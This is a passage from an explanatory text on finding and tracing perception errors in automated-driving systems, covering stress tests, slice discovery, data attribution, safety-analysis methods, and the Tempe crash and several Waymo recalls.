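Underspecification is different from an insufficiency of specification, which lies in the requirements. Underspecification is a property of a training procedure, and researchers detect it by comparing models with equal scores.

An insufficient specification and disagreement between copies of a detector can each occur without the other. If the labelling rules class scooter riders as pedestrians, every copy learns to do the same, so the copies agree even though the specification is insufficient. Conversely, copies may disagree about signs in a sandstorm, which is harmless if the vehicle never drives in one.

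A missing requirement can leave dangerous behaviour to chance. If no requirement mentions snow, one random seed may produce a detector that works in snow and another may produce one that doesn't. A team can investigate by training several copies with different seeds and testing them all in snow. If some succeed, the team can add examples with snow to the validation data and select one of those copies. If all of them fail in the same way, choosing another seed will not help, and the team should examine the data, labels, loss and architecture.

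### Stress tests by slice and by simulation

D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test. For the BSI detector, a stratified test would compare scores across levels of fog already in the test data, and a shifted test would use images from a new camera. A contrastive test would show the same sign with and without a branch to check whether the answer changes. High scores on ordinary benchmarks do not replace these tests. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) found that medical AI models with similar benchmark scores reacted very differently when researchers removed information or changed the format of questions.

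Slices (subsets that share a property) can also guide the choice of test images. Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious*, asked a large language model to suggest risky conditions for pedestrian detection, so that engineers would overlook fewer of them. He reduced the suggestions to six slices that simple programs could detect, such as night, small pedestrians and people near vehicles, and weighted each by risk. He then selected the 200 riskiest of 1,000 street images. Of these, 98.5% revealed a critical failure, compared with 34.0% of a random selection.

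That comparison makes the method look better than it is. Hüger counts a failure as critical only if the image belongs to one of his slices, and 634 of the 1,000 images belonged to none. A random selection could therefore score only about 37% even if the detector failed on every eligible image. The detector was also very weak, missing 95.5% of pedestrians in the random selection and 87.3% in the risky one, so the risky images were not harder per pedestrian.

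His rule that engineers must report which slices have too little data is more useful. Only two of the 1,000 images were taken at night, so no method of selecting test images could have produced a proper night test. Even if the two night images were independent and the model succeeded on both, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of 78%. The final six slices include neither fog nor snow, so a language model's suggestions do not guarantee a complete list.

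In *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, Schäfer and Cichon (2025) test the whole vehicle's response instead. They divide the operational design domain (ODD) into narrow parts and simulate obstacles as plain cubes of various sizes. Each test ends in a crash or a safe stop. This avoids having to list every kind of obstacle, but cubes cannot test whether a detector can read a sign.

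Many stress tests alter existing images. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, checked how well this predicts real performance. They trained 18 classifiers to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays, each on images from one of two makes of scanner, and tested them on images from the other make. When accuracy fell on the other make's images, tests that used simple changes to brightness, contrast or sharpness underestimated the drop. They also trained a generative model to redraw each X-ray as though the other scanner had taken it. The changes in accuracy on these redrawn images correlated at 0.93 with the real changes, compared with 0.30 for the best of the simple alterations.

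The 0.93 may partly reflect an easy distinction, since accuracy fell on one make of scanner and rose on the other. Agreement in ranking was more modest, at 0.49 against 0.13. On mammograms, tests on the generated images underestimated the drop for one scanner. Training the generative model also requires images from the new scanner, although these need no diagnosis. For a stop-sign detector, the equivalent would be real recordings of fog in which the signs are not labelled.

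### The BSI detector's verification

In the BSI example, the safeguard against a shared gap is separate verification data made by people outside the development team. Hawkins advises against balancing these data the way the team balances the development data. Separate staff are less likely to repeat the developers' habits, but they work from the same list of conditions. Unless they are free to question that list, they can add the thickest fog on it and still leave out snow if the list omits it.

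The team increases each condition until the detector no longer meets its requirement. It uses DeepCert, which combines tests with formal verification (mathematical proof). The haze limit of 0.5 given earlier comes from this procedure. Hawkins wants the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but he reports no measurements of human drivers, so the result does not show that it can.

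It is also unclear what density of real fog the haze level represents. If 0.5 means an even mixture of the clear image and the colour of the fog, a sign keeps half its contrast. Under the fog formula given earlier, with a density of 0.03 per metre, a sign keeps that much contrast only up to about 23 metres, far short of the 80 metres in the safety requirement. At 80 metres, 9% of the contrast remains, which corresponds to a haze level of 0.91. The team alters existing images when it cannot obtain real ones of a condition, but the results from X-ray scanners suggest that simple alterations can make a model look more robust than it is. The team should therefore confirm the limit with recordings in real fog before relying on it.

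If the detector fails and the team retrains it with more foggy images, the people who made the verification data should collect new verification images for the next attempt. Otherwise the developers will gradually fit the detector to the old ones, and a pass will no longer be independent evidence.

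## Tracing an error back to the specification

A failed test shows which signs a detector got wrong but not why. Missing images, an undersized network, a poor loss function and an unclear labelling rule can all produce the same wrong label, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. The University of York's *Identifying machine learning deviations* asks developers to look for the possible sources of these errors and warns that this is often harder than in traditional systems, because models are hard to explain. Its entry for practical guidance is "To be determined". Engineers have usable methods, but most produce hypotheses that only an experiment can confirm.

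### From a wrong label to an experiment

Suppose a branch hides half of a stop sign, and the BSI detector draws a correct box around the sign but labels it "other sign". The team first runs the recorded frame through the same version of the software. If the error does not recur, the cause may be timing, memory or hardware. If it does recur, the team runs the uncompressed model on an ordinary computer. A correct label there would suggest that the cause is the compression or a fault in the vehicle's computer. The team also checks that the first processing stage did not damage the image, and that each class number stands for the same sign in the training software and in the vehicle.

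The team cannot tell from one image whether an error is systematic or random, since a detector that meets its 95% target can still fail on one frame in 20. The team therefore looks for the slice of the data that the error belongs to. It can edit the picture, for example by removing the branch or brightening the scene, and see which edit corrects the label. If removing the branch corrects it, the team collects new images of half-hidden stop signs and measures the error rate on them.

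Next the team writes down the rival explanations and what each one predicts, changes one thing, retrains and compares. Retraining with a different random seed can change the results even if nothing else changes, especially on unusual images. Suppose the error rate on half-hidden signs has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between copies. With five copies of the old version and five of the new, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 3 × √(2/5), or about 1.9 points. A two-point improvement could easily be chance, but a ten-point improvement is very unlikely to be. The team should confirm the final repair on images it did not use to choose between explanations.

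### The sign each cause leaves

| Cause | What the training data show | Change that should help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Few or no images of the slice, and the model fits those few | New, varied images of the slice |
| Model too simple | Plenty of images, but the model fails on them even in training | A larger network or sharper input |
| Poor loss | Plenty of images, but the model fails on them even in training | More weight on the same images |
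| Bad labelling rule | The model matches its labels, but the labels do not match the intention | A new rule and corrected labels |

A team can distinguish an undersized model from a poor loss by changing the loss weights. If giving half-hidden signs more weight corrects the errors on them and adds few elsewhere, the network had enough capacity and the loss caused the errors. If the errors merely move to other signs, the network is probably too small. High training error can also result from random labelling mistakes or from stopping training too early, so the team should rule these out before it asks for a bigger computer.

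Missing data and a poor loss are easy to confuse, because adding images of a slice also increases its weight in the average loss. To separate the two effects, the team can repeat the slice's existing images until it makes up the same share of the data as it would with new ones. If repetition helps as much as new images do, the slice had too little weight in the loss.

Byrd and Lipton found that weighting the loss has little lasting effect on a network that already fits all its training images, so the loss may still be at fault even if changing its weights does not correct the error.

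### One stop sign, four explanations

The figures in this example are invented. A detector labels 40% of 200 new images of half-hidden stop signs as "other sign", compared with 3% of clear stop signs. Four teams get this result, but the cause is different for each team. The lower half of the table gives the error rate on the new images after each change, averaged over several copies.

| Invented figures | Missing data | Model too simple | Poor loss | Bad labelling rule |
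|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hidden stop signs in the training data | 12 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Training errors, judged by the labels | 0% | 38% | 36% | 2% |
| Training errors, judged by the intention | 0% | 38% | 36% | 40% |
| New images, no change | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| New images, existing examples weighted tenfold | 38% | 34% | 9% | 41% |
| New images, 2,000 examples added | 8% | 39% | 29% | 40% |
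| New images, larger network | 39% | 9% | 12% | 41% |
| New images, labels corrected | 40% | 40% | 40% | 7% |

With 200 images, an error rate of 40% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the differences between 38% and 41% are within sampling error.

The first team's model already fits its 12 examples perfectly, so giving them more weight has no effect. Adding 2,000 new examples reduces the error rate to 8%. The second team's model fails on 38% of its own training examples. Giving them more weight slightly lowers the error rate on half-hidden signs but raises it from 3% to 9% on clear stop signs. Only a larger network handles both kinds of sign.

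For the third team, the same extra weight cuts the error rate to 9%, while errors on clear signs rise only to 4%. Adding 2,000 examples also lowers the error rate somewhat, but so does counting the old examples twice, which brings it to 30%. The new images helped by increasing the weight of the slice, not by adding variety.

Under the fourth team's rule, annotators named a sign only if they could read it, so they labelled 40% of the half-hidden stop signs "other sign". The model reproduces these labels almost perfectly, and adding more images labelled under the same rule does not help. The team found the problem only because someone judged the new images by what the sign actually was; with test labels made under the same rule, the error rate would have been about 2%.

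### Finding the slice automatically

In the example, the branch was an obvious suspect. Often the team has thousands of errors and no idea what they have in common. Slice discovery algorithms search for groups of similar images on which a model does badly. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines such a group S by the condition

average loss in S > average loss overall + ε

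where ε is a threshold that the engineers choose. The group should also be coherent enough for a person to interpret. The search needs images that the model was not trained on, because deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly and leave few errors there to group.

*Domino* (2022) is a standard method for finding weak slices, which are groups of similar images on which a model performs poorly. It uses CLIP to turn each image into a list of numbers, groups images that have similar numbers and similar errors, and retrieves a text description for each group. It was tested on datasets with weak slices created on purpose, so its results could be checked against known answers that a team with a real dataset doesn't have.

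In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether such groups help people reach correct conclusions. They showed 15 participants 40 slices from Domino and a similar algorithm, PlaneSpot, as well as random samples of errors, and asked them to describe where an object detector did badly. To check each of the resulting 180 hypotheses, the researchers gathered up to 40 matching images and compared the detector's accuracy on them with its accuracy on typical images of the same object.

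Participants' descriptions were more likely to be correct for the algorithms' slices than for random errors. But a description's correctness was not significantly associated with how many images in the slice it fitted, and different people often described the same slice differently. To check the descriptions, the researchers found matching images by their similarity to the text, which may favour unusually clear examples.

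A coherent slice can mislead because the algorithm selects for errors. Suppose it returns 20 misread stop signs, all in snow. If the dataset contains 1,000 snowy stop signs and the detector reads the other 980 correctly, its error rate in snow is only 2%. A team that responded by collecting more images in a snowy region would waste its effort, and Johnson and colleagues warn that the change could even make the model worse on other groups. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) therefore treats slice discovery as a way to generate hypotheses. To validate one, engineers need all the images that match the description, including those the model got right.

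*HiBug2* (2025) starts from tags instead, such as the colour or pose of an object, and looks for error slices, which are combinations of tags with many errors. When its developers repaired one slice, performance also improved on slices that shared some of its tags, so they conclude that slices are not necessarily distinct bugs. They also found no standard way to evaluate slice discovery, since real error slices have no ground truth. A claim that one method beats another therefore depends heavily on the chosen test.

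Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, object that most methods take their explanations from a separate language model, which has no access to how the failing model reached its answer. They use concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts that people understand and then calculate the label from those predictions alone. For a stop sign, the concepts might be an octagonal outline and the word STOP. For each misclassified image, the method scores concept i by

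Tᵢ = (1 − cᵢ) · D(ŷ with i absent, ŷ) + cᵢ · D(ŷ with i present, ŷ)

Here cᵢ is the predicted probability of the concept, ŷ is the model's original set of label probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much a changed set differs from ŷ.

Suppose the model gives "octagonal outline" a probability of 0.4 and "stop sign" a probability of 0.3. If setting the outline to absent lowers the stop-sign probability to 0.1 and setting it to present raises it to 0.9, the outline's score is about 0.39. If the same changes to "rust" move the stop-sign probability only to 0.28 or 0.32, the score for rust is about 0.001. The outline therefore matters to the answer, but a high score alone does not show that the model predicted the outline wrongly. A later step groups the errors using both the predicted and the true concepts.

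Konforti and colleagues report that CB-SLICE recovered known biases better than earlier methods on several benchmarks. The method works only for models with a concept layer, which an ordinary YOLO detector lacks. It also needs a list of concepts, and its explanations can't include a concept missing from that list, such as "partly hidden". Their premise that systematic errors must originate in the concept predictions is too strong, because the step from concepts to label can also be wrong.

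### Sorting the detector's mistakes

Engineers can also sort errors by what went wrong in the output. A detector may miss a sign, place its box badly, give it the wrong label, detect it twice or detect a sign that does not exist. The engineers then correct one kind of error by hand and recalculate the score to see how much that kind had lowered it.

In another invented example, a detector gets 100 stop signs wrong. It returns no box for 55, a bad box with the right label for 15, a good box with the wrong label for 20, and a bad box with the wrong label for 10. Correcting only the boxes fixes 15 signs, correcting only the labels fixes 20, and correcting both fixes 45.

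The breakdown of errors by kind suggests where to look first. If many of the model's boxes enclose only the visible half of a sign, the team should check how annotators drew boxes around partly hidden signs. Signs with no box may be too small in the image, or the training data may contain too few like them. The team can't tell which from the error counts, so it still has to retrain the model to find out.

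### From a prediction back to the training images

Data attribution methods estimate how much each training image contributed to a particular prediction. The direct way is to remove one image, retrain, and see how the prediction changes. For about 41,600 training images, that would take 41,600 retrainings. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, replace the retraining with a formula:

Δ ≈ (1/n) · ∇ℓ(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z)

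Δ is the estimated change in the loss on the test image if the team removes image z from the n training images. Each ∇ℓ is a gradient, which lists how fast the loss on one image changes with each parameter. H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. If Δ is negative, removing z should reduce the error.

A model with one parameter shows how accurate the estimate is. In the earlier case of stop signs 40 metres away, a model with a squared-error loss learns a width of 16.92 pixels from four correct training boxes of 18.8 pixels and one half box of 9.4. By the same reasoning, removing the half box should raise the predicted width by (16.92 − 9.4) / 5 = 1.50 pixels, to 18.42. Retraining without it gives 18.8, an increase of 1.88 pixels, so the estimate has the right direction and is 80% of the actual change. With 1,000 boxes, it would be 99.9% of the actual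 change.

For the misread stop sign, the team would look at the training images with the most harmful influence. If most are half-hidden stop signs labelled "other sign", the labelling rule is the likely cause. If none shows a half-hidden stop sign, the data may lack them. But the method can rank only images in the training set, so it can't identify missing ones.

The main criticism is that these estimates are unstable in deep networks. The formula assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, but a deep network's loss is nearly flat in many directions, and dividing by a curvature close to zero produces very large numbers. With a curvature of 0.001, the formula multiplies a gradient by 1,000. Engineers usually add a small constant to the curvature to prevent this. Adding 0.01 lowers the factor to about 91, and adding 0.1 lowers it to about 10. The choice of constant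 is arbitrary, but it can change which images rank highest. For a network with ten million parameters, H would also have 100 trillion entries, so engineers have to approximate it.

There is also no clear standard for checking the estimates. Removing one training image usually changes a prediction less than changing the random seed does, so retraining once without it cannot show whether the estimate was right.

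One reply is to examine groups of images and average over several trained copies, since both steps reduce the effect of chance. Another is that the formula estimates only how this particular trained network would change if developers adjusted it slightly without the image, so it need not predict the result of retraining from scratch. The second reply defends the formula but makes its result less useful to a team that intends to retrain.

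Some later methods compare gradients at several points saved during training, which requires no Hessian. Others train many models on random subsets of the data and fit a simple equation that predicts a model's output based on the images in its subset. This comes closer to measuring the effect of removing an image, but takes hundreds of training runs or more. Some versions use random projections to compress the gradients and need only a few trained models.

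A fair test of any of these methods holds back some randomly chosen subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and compares the actual outputs with the predicted ones. A safety team needs only a simpler test, in which it removes or relabels the top-ranked group, retrains several copies of the model, and does the same with a random group of equal size. If only the first change corrects the stop sign error, the ranking was useful, regardless of its numerical accuracy.

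### Reasoning forwards from causes and backwards from hazards

These tools need an error to start from, but safety analysis can begin earlier, with a list of what might go wrong. Burton's causal model, adapted from a general model of dependable computing, starts with the cause of the insufficiency, such as a limit of the training data or architecture. It then follows the chain described earlier, from the insufficiency through a triggering condition and a wrong output to a failure, which later processing may still prevent.

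Burton's scheme for analysing this chain is loosely based on the bow-tie diagram, which has a hazardous event at its centre, causes on the left and consequences on the right. Design measures, such as balancing the training data, act on the left, while operational measures act on the right by catching errors that remain. The scheme also includes factors that weaken these measures, such as a lack of images of a rare class.

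Engineers can trace the chain between a specification and an error in either direction. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they work forward from each possible weakness to its effects, while in fault tree analysis they work back from a hazard to its possible causes. Burton applies FMEA to a pedestrian detector. One row of his table links incorrect classification to a lack of generalisation, and lists underspecification as the cause and a balanced training set as the remedy.

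The table is harder to use in reverse, from an error to its cause. Poor generalisation is listed as an explanation for wrong labels, missed pedestrians and false detections, and unreliable confidence values can also explain wrong labels. An engineer who starts from a wrong label therefore has two possible explanations and still needs the experiments to choose between them.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies safety analysis to datasets as well as to models. ISO's August 2024 draft has a clause on dataset safety analysis and another on analysis based on test results. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) explains how four established methods suit dataset safety analysis.

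| Method | Question about the stop-sign data | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | What if there are no half-hidden signs, fewer than planned, or wrong ones? | Depends on expert judgement and much labour |
| Fault tree analysis | Which gaps in the data could make the vehicle miss a sign? | Someone has to name the hazard first |
| FMEA | What follows if annotators box only the visible half? | May miss interactions between failures |
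| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Which decisions let the vehicle drive on without braking? | Needs expertise and produces many scenarios |

STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats an accident as a failure of control. In the four-step example in ISO's draft, analysts define the purpose, model who or what controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and look for scenarios that could cause them. For the stop-sign detector, an unsafe control action is a failure to brake when a sign is within braking distance. The cause could be a wrong label, or a manager's decision to release the detector based on its average score, without results for half-hidden signs. An FMEA of the dataset alone would not include the manager's decision.

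Safety analysis still depends on someone questioning the requirements themselves. In an example from Abbaspour and colleagues, a dataset's annotated pedestrians may be at most 70% hidden. Their boundary tests accept a pedestrian who is 69.9% hidden and reject one who is 70.1% hidden. These tests check whether the dataset meets the requirement, but not whether 70% is the right limit. If the vehicle has to react to people who are 80% hidden, the requirement excludes necessary images, and the tests help ensure that those images are left out.

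### When several causes are each enough

The procedure so far changes one thing at a time and looks for the change that helps. Critics can object that an error often has several causes, so choosing one to blame is partly a matter of convenience. In the invented example, either more weight or a larger network repaired the third team's detector. The error depended on a small network and a low weight together, so the experiment cannot show that either one was "the" cause.

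The opposite case is more dangerous, because two causes may each be sufficient alone. Suppose that a team has almost no images of half-hidden stop signs, and that its labelling rule would also have called them "other sign". The invented error rates are:

| | Old images | 2,000 images added |
|---|---|---|
| Old labelling rule | 40% | 40% |
| New labelling rule | 40% | 8% |

A team that tried each change separately would wrongly conclude that neither the data nor the rule was at fault. It has to make both changes together to see that both were. Testing every combination of four possible causes takes 2⁴ = 16 versions, or 80 training runs if each version is trained five times. A team can reduce the number of runs by first inspecting the labels and counting the images, which requires no training.

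The team can still divide the blame by formula. If it changes the rule first, the rule gets no credit and the images get all 32 points. In the other order, the credit is reversed. Averaging the two orders gives 16 points to each. This division is consistent, but averaging is a convention.

The cause one identifies also depends on what one compares the error with. The branch explains why the detector misread this sign and not an unobstructed one, while the training data may explain why this detector misread it when a competitor's did not. Both explanations are correct, but blaming only the branch does not help the company improve the detector.

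An analysis can miss a cause if its scope is too narrow. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The system mistakes a similar road nearby for a motorway and offers the function there. Under ISO 26262, the analysts gave this hazard the lowest rating, which carries no special safety requirements, because the driver is responsible for checking the road, and they traced the causes no further. Under ISO 21448, they treated the same event as a hazard that needed further investigation and used a tree of causes to trace it to a problem in what the perception model had learned.

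An experiment can rule out a proposed cause of an error, for example if adding 2,000 correctly labelled images to the training data makes no difference and no second cause is masking their effect. Among the causes that remain, engineers can reasonably choose to fix the one whose repair costs least, has the fewest side effects or also improves results on other slices of the data. They don't have to identify a single cause, because under ISO's definition an insufficiency of specification only has to contribute to the hazardous behaviour.

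The team should record every contributing cause, including those it decides not to repair. For example, if the team adds a map that marks every stop sign, the vehicle may stop correctly even though the detector still misreads half-hidden signs. A later team that reuses the detector in a vehicle without the map needs to know that the training data still has this gap.

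## What accident investigations and recalls show

Developers of a driving system can test explanations of an error by retraining the system, but outsiders have to infer the cause from published records. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, and manufacturers must report safety defects to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The resulting documents describe in detail what some vehicles did, but contain little information about how developers had trained the driving systems.

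### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports, based on the system's recorded data, that the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

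| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
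| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and its goal, which depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane typically had the goal of moving along that lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the object's earlier positions. At 3.9 seconds, for instance, it had kept the class "vehicle" for only 0.3 seconds. At a normal walking pace, the woman would have moved about 40 centimetres in that time, probably too little to outweigh the assumption that vehicles follow their lane.

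Uber's system also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict from their movement that they would cross, but only while it continued to classify them as pedestrians. According to NTSB, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". In ISO's terms this is an insufficiency of specification, although NTSB does not use that expression. Yet operators told the investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalking pedestrians during automated driving, and Uber's training course prepared them for this. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

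NTSB attributes both the wrong path and the wrong class to the system's lack of consideration for jaywalkers. This explanation is convincing for the path, because NTSB describes the rules that produced it, but incomplete for the class. The system assigned goals only after it had classified an object, and NTSB does not explain how the lack of a crosswalk could have affected the classification. The classifier may have used the object's position on the map, its training data may have contained few people pushing bicycles across open road, or annotators may have had no clear rule for labelling them, an ambiguity that other datasets share. These are guesses, since NTSB's account of the classifier does not cover its training data or labels.

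Uber had also designed the system to suppress braking for one second after it recognised an emergency, because the company feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The system recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. After the delay, it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

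A rough calculation suggests that the wrong predictions mattered more than the delay. The system's braking was limited to 7 m/s² and could increase by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Even if the system had started to brake at once, the impact speed would have been more than 30 miles an hour. But 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was about 74 metres away. If the system had predicted the crossing then, half the permitted braking would have stopped the car in about 64 metres.

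The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures as one contributing factor. The design can still count as insufficient, because it contributed to the crash. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them.

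After the crash, Uber changed its software so that it could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk and would keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed. Uber also removed the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It then simulated the crash with its September 2018 software and reported that this version would have classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres and braked more than four seconds before the original impact.

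The simulation replaced the whole software version at once, so it cannot show which change caused the new result. It does suggest that something in the perception system had also improved, because a new list of goals would not by itself change the classification from "bicycle" to "pedestrian". The NTSB mentions that Uber had changed how the system combined sensor data, but not whether Uber had retrained the classifier.

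### A pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix. It had no passengers, and nobody was hurt. In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, the company lists four conditions that had to occur together:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
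- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the vehicle's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the vehicle would have avoided.

The perception system therefore detected the pole but gave it the wrong score. Waymo does not define the score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision would do, which would let a vehicle drive over a plastic bag without braking.

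The map and the score seem to have had different kinds of gap. Waymo says the new map "meets Waymo specifications" near poles because it includes the hard edge. If those specifications already existed before the crash, the written rule was sound and the map did not follow it. There is much less evidence about the score. If a trained model produced it, poles inside the roadway may have been rare in the training data, or the labels may have recorded the wrong kind of damage. Alternatively, an engineer may have set the score by hand for a whole class of objects.

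*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on a vehicle safety blog, criticises the filing for not explaining how a low score for utility poles got through peer review, simulation and road testing. Part of the reason may be that a test lacking any one of the four conditions would not have ended in this kind of crash. The blogger suspects that the car could have driven straight down the alley without trouble. A test plan with pairwise coverage would not necessarily have included all four conditions at once.

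Waymo updated both the software and the map, and all the affected vehicles had both updates by 6 June 2024. According to Waymo's description, either update could have prevented the crash, so the updates do not show what had been wrong with the score.

### Stopped school buses

Two other Waymo recalls concern predictions of what other vehicles will do. The earlier one followed contact with a pickup truck that was being towed backwards in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* identifies the risk as incorrect prediction of another vehicle's motion. The system may have expected the truck to move in the direction it was facing, but that is an inference. The same error could come from a lack of towed vehicles in the training data or from a hand-written rule.

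The later recall is better explained. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns vehicles that stopped, or began to stop, for such a bus and then drove on too early. It covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and of no collisions.

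Waymo had designed its vehicles not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. The system could classify a vehicle that was yielding to a stopped bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the vehicle would then drive on. The design feature was not new, but this behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users.

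The filing indicates fairly clearly that the vehicle had two instructions, to stay stopped for the bus and not to impede it, and that the system prioritised the wrong one when they conflicted. Waymo's remedy changed that priority. The gap was in planning logic rather than in recognising school buses, since a vehicle that had begun to yield had evidently recognised the bus. The new prediction method may even have been more accurate on average, but Waymo does not give its test results or state whether the method was a trained model.

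This explanation covers only some of the incidents. Waymo's engineers found the behaviour while investigating "increased rates" of vehicles passing school buses, which implies that some had done so before the August release. Besides changing priorities, the remedy included other improvements to behaviour around school buses. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes an incident in which a Waymo vehicle failed to "stop and remain stopped" for a bus. A vehicle that never stops may have a different problem from one that stops and sets off again.

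Later events strengthen this doubt. Waymo finished installing the new software on 17 November 2025. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had listed 19 violations, at least five after Waymo's update. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that the NTSB is also investigating a January 2026 incident in which Waymo vehicles illegally passed a stopped school bus.

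In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had failed. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, most of the violations came after the date Waymo said it had installed it. The software change may have removed one cause and left another. The count also depends on how many buses the vehicles meet and how many incidents people report, so it does not prove that the change was useless.

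### Construction zones and floodwater

A Waymo recall involves perception more directly. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), first filed on 17 June, covers 3,871 vehicles that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo lists 13 events. In April, six vehicles in Phoenix "did not recognize" ramp closure signs and drove past them. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane.

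Waymo says the system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards (a planning problem), failed to recognise the construction zone (a perception problem), or both. Its description of the Phoenix events better supports the perception explanation. It does not say which explanation applies to San Francisco.

In the amended version of 2 July, Waymo describes a remedy that addresses both explanations. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more priority over other hazards and slows the vehicle when it may already be inside one. The company also added operational measures to identify planned construction zones in advance. These would help whether the missed signs were absent from the training data, too small in the image or outside the list of classes, so they are not evidence for any one of these causes.

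The Straits Times reports that California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026 after further incidents in which vehicles entered active construction zones, and that Waymo then stopped freeway driving nationwide. On 19 November the company filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes and was still developing a remedy. Either the June remedy was incomplete or the new events had another cause. Waymo attributes them to "unusual circumstances".

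Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, over how its vehicles respond to hand-directed traffic. The recall was prompted by a collision in which a Waymo vehicle had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, and reports that each recall covers all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. If the system dropped the instruction when it lost sight of the officer, nobody had adequately specified how long an instruction lasts. That would resemble the Tempe design, which discarded the woman's movement history whenever the system reclassified her. The news reports are consistent with this reading but do not confirm it.

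A recall over flooded roads shows that a vehicle can have an accident in bad weather even when it detects the hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, states that the vehicle detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The gap was in the response to a detected flood on faster roads. The detector's output was right, so more training images of floods would not have helped.

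Waymo first narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep vehicles away from faster roads with a high risk of flooding. These measures do not correct how the vehicles respond to flooded roads, and they depend on forecasting where water will collect. NHTSA asked for an amended report because Waymo had not yet described a final remedy.

### What the public records leave out

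Recall reports have a field for the cause of the defect, but in all five Waymo filings described above it is blank or contains "NR", for "not reported". Readers have to infer the cause from the company's own descriptions of the defect and the remedy. In the Tempe investigation, an independent agency, the NTSB, examined second-by-second data. But it depended on Uber for that data and for the simulation of the new software, and it concentrated on Uber's safety culture.

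The filings also do not show how often the errors occur. Waymo lists 100% of the recalled vehicles as having the defect because they all run the affected software or design. The 12 school bus citations are of little use for estimating the failure rate without a count of the stopped buses that the vehicles encountered. Citations, crashes and media reports also reveal only some errors, since the public is unlikely to hear about a misclassified roadside object if nothing happens as a result.

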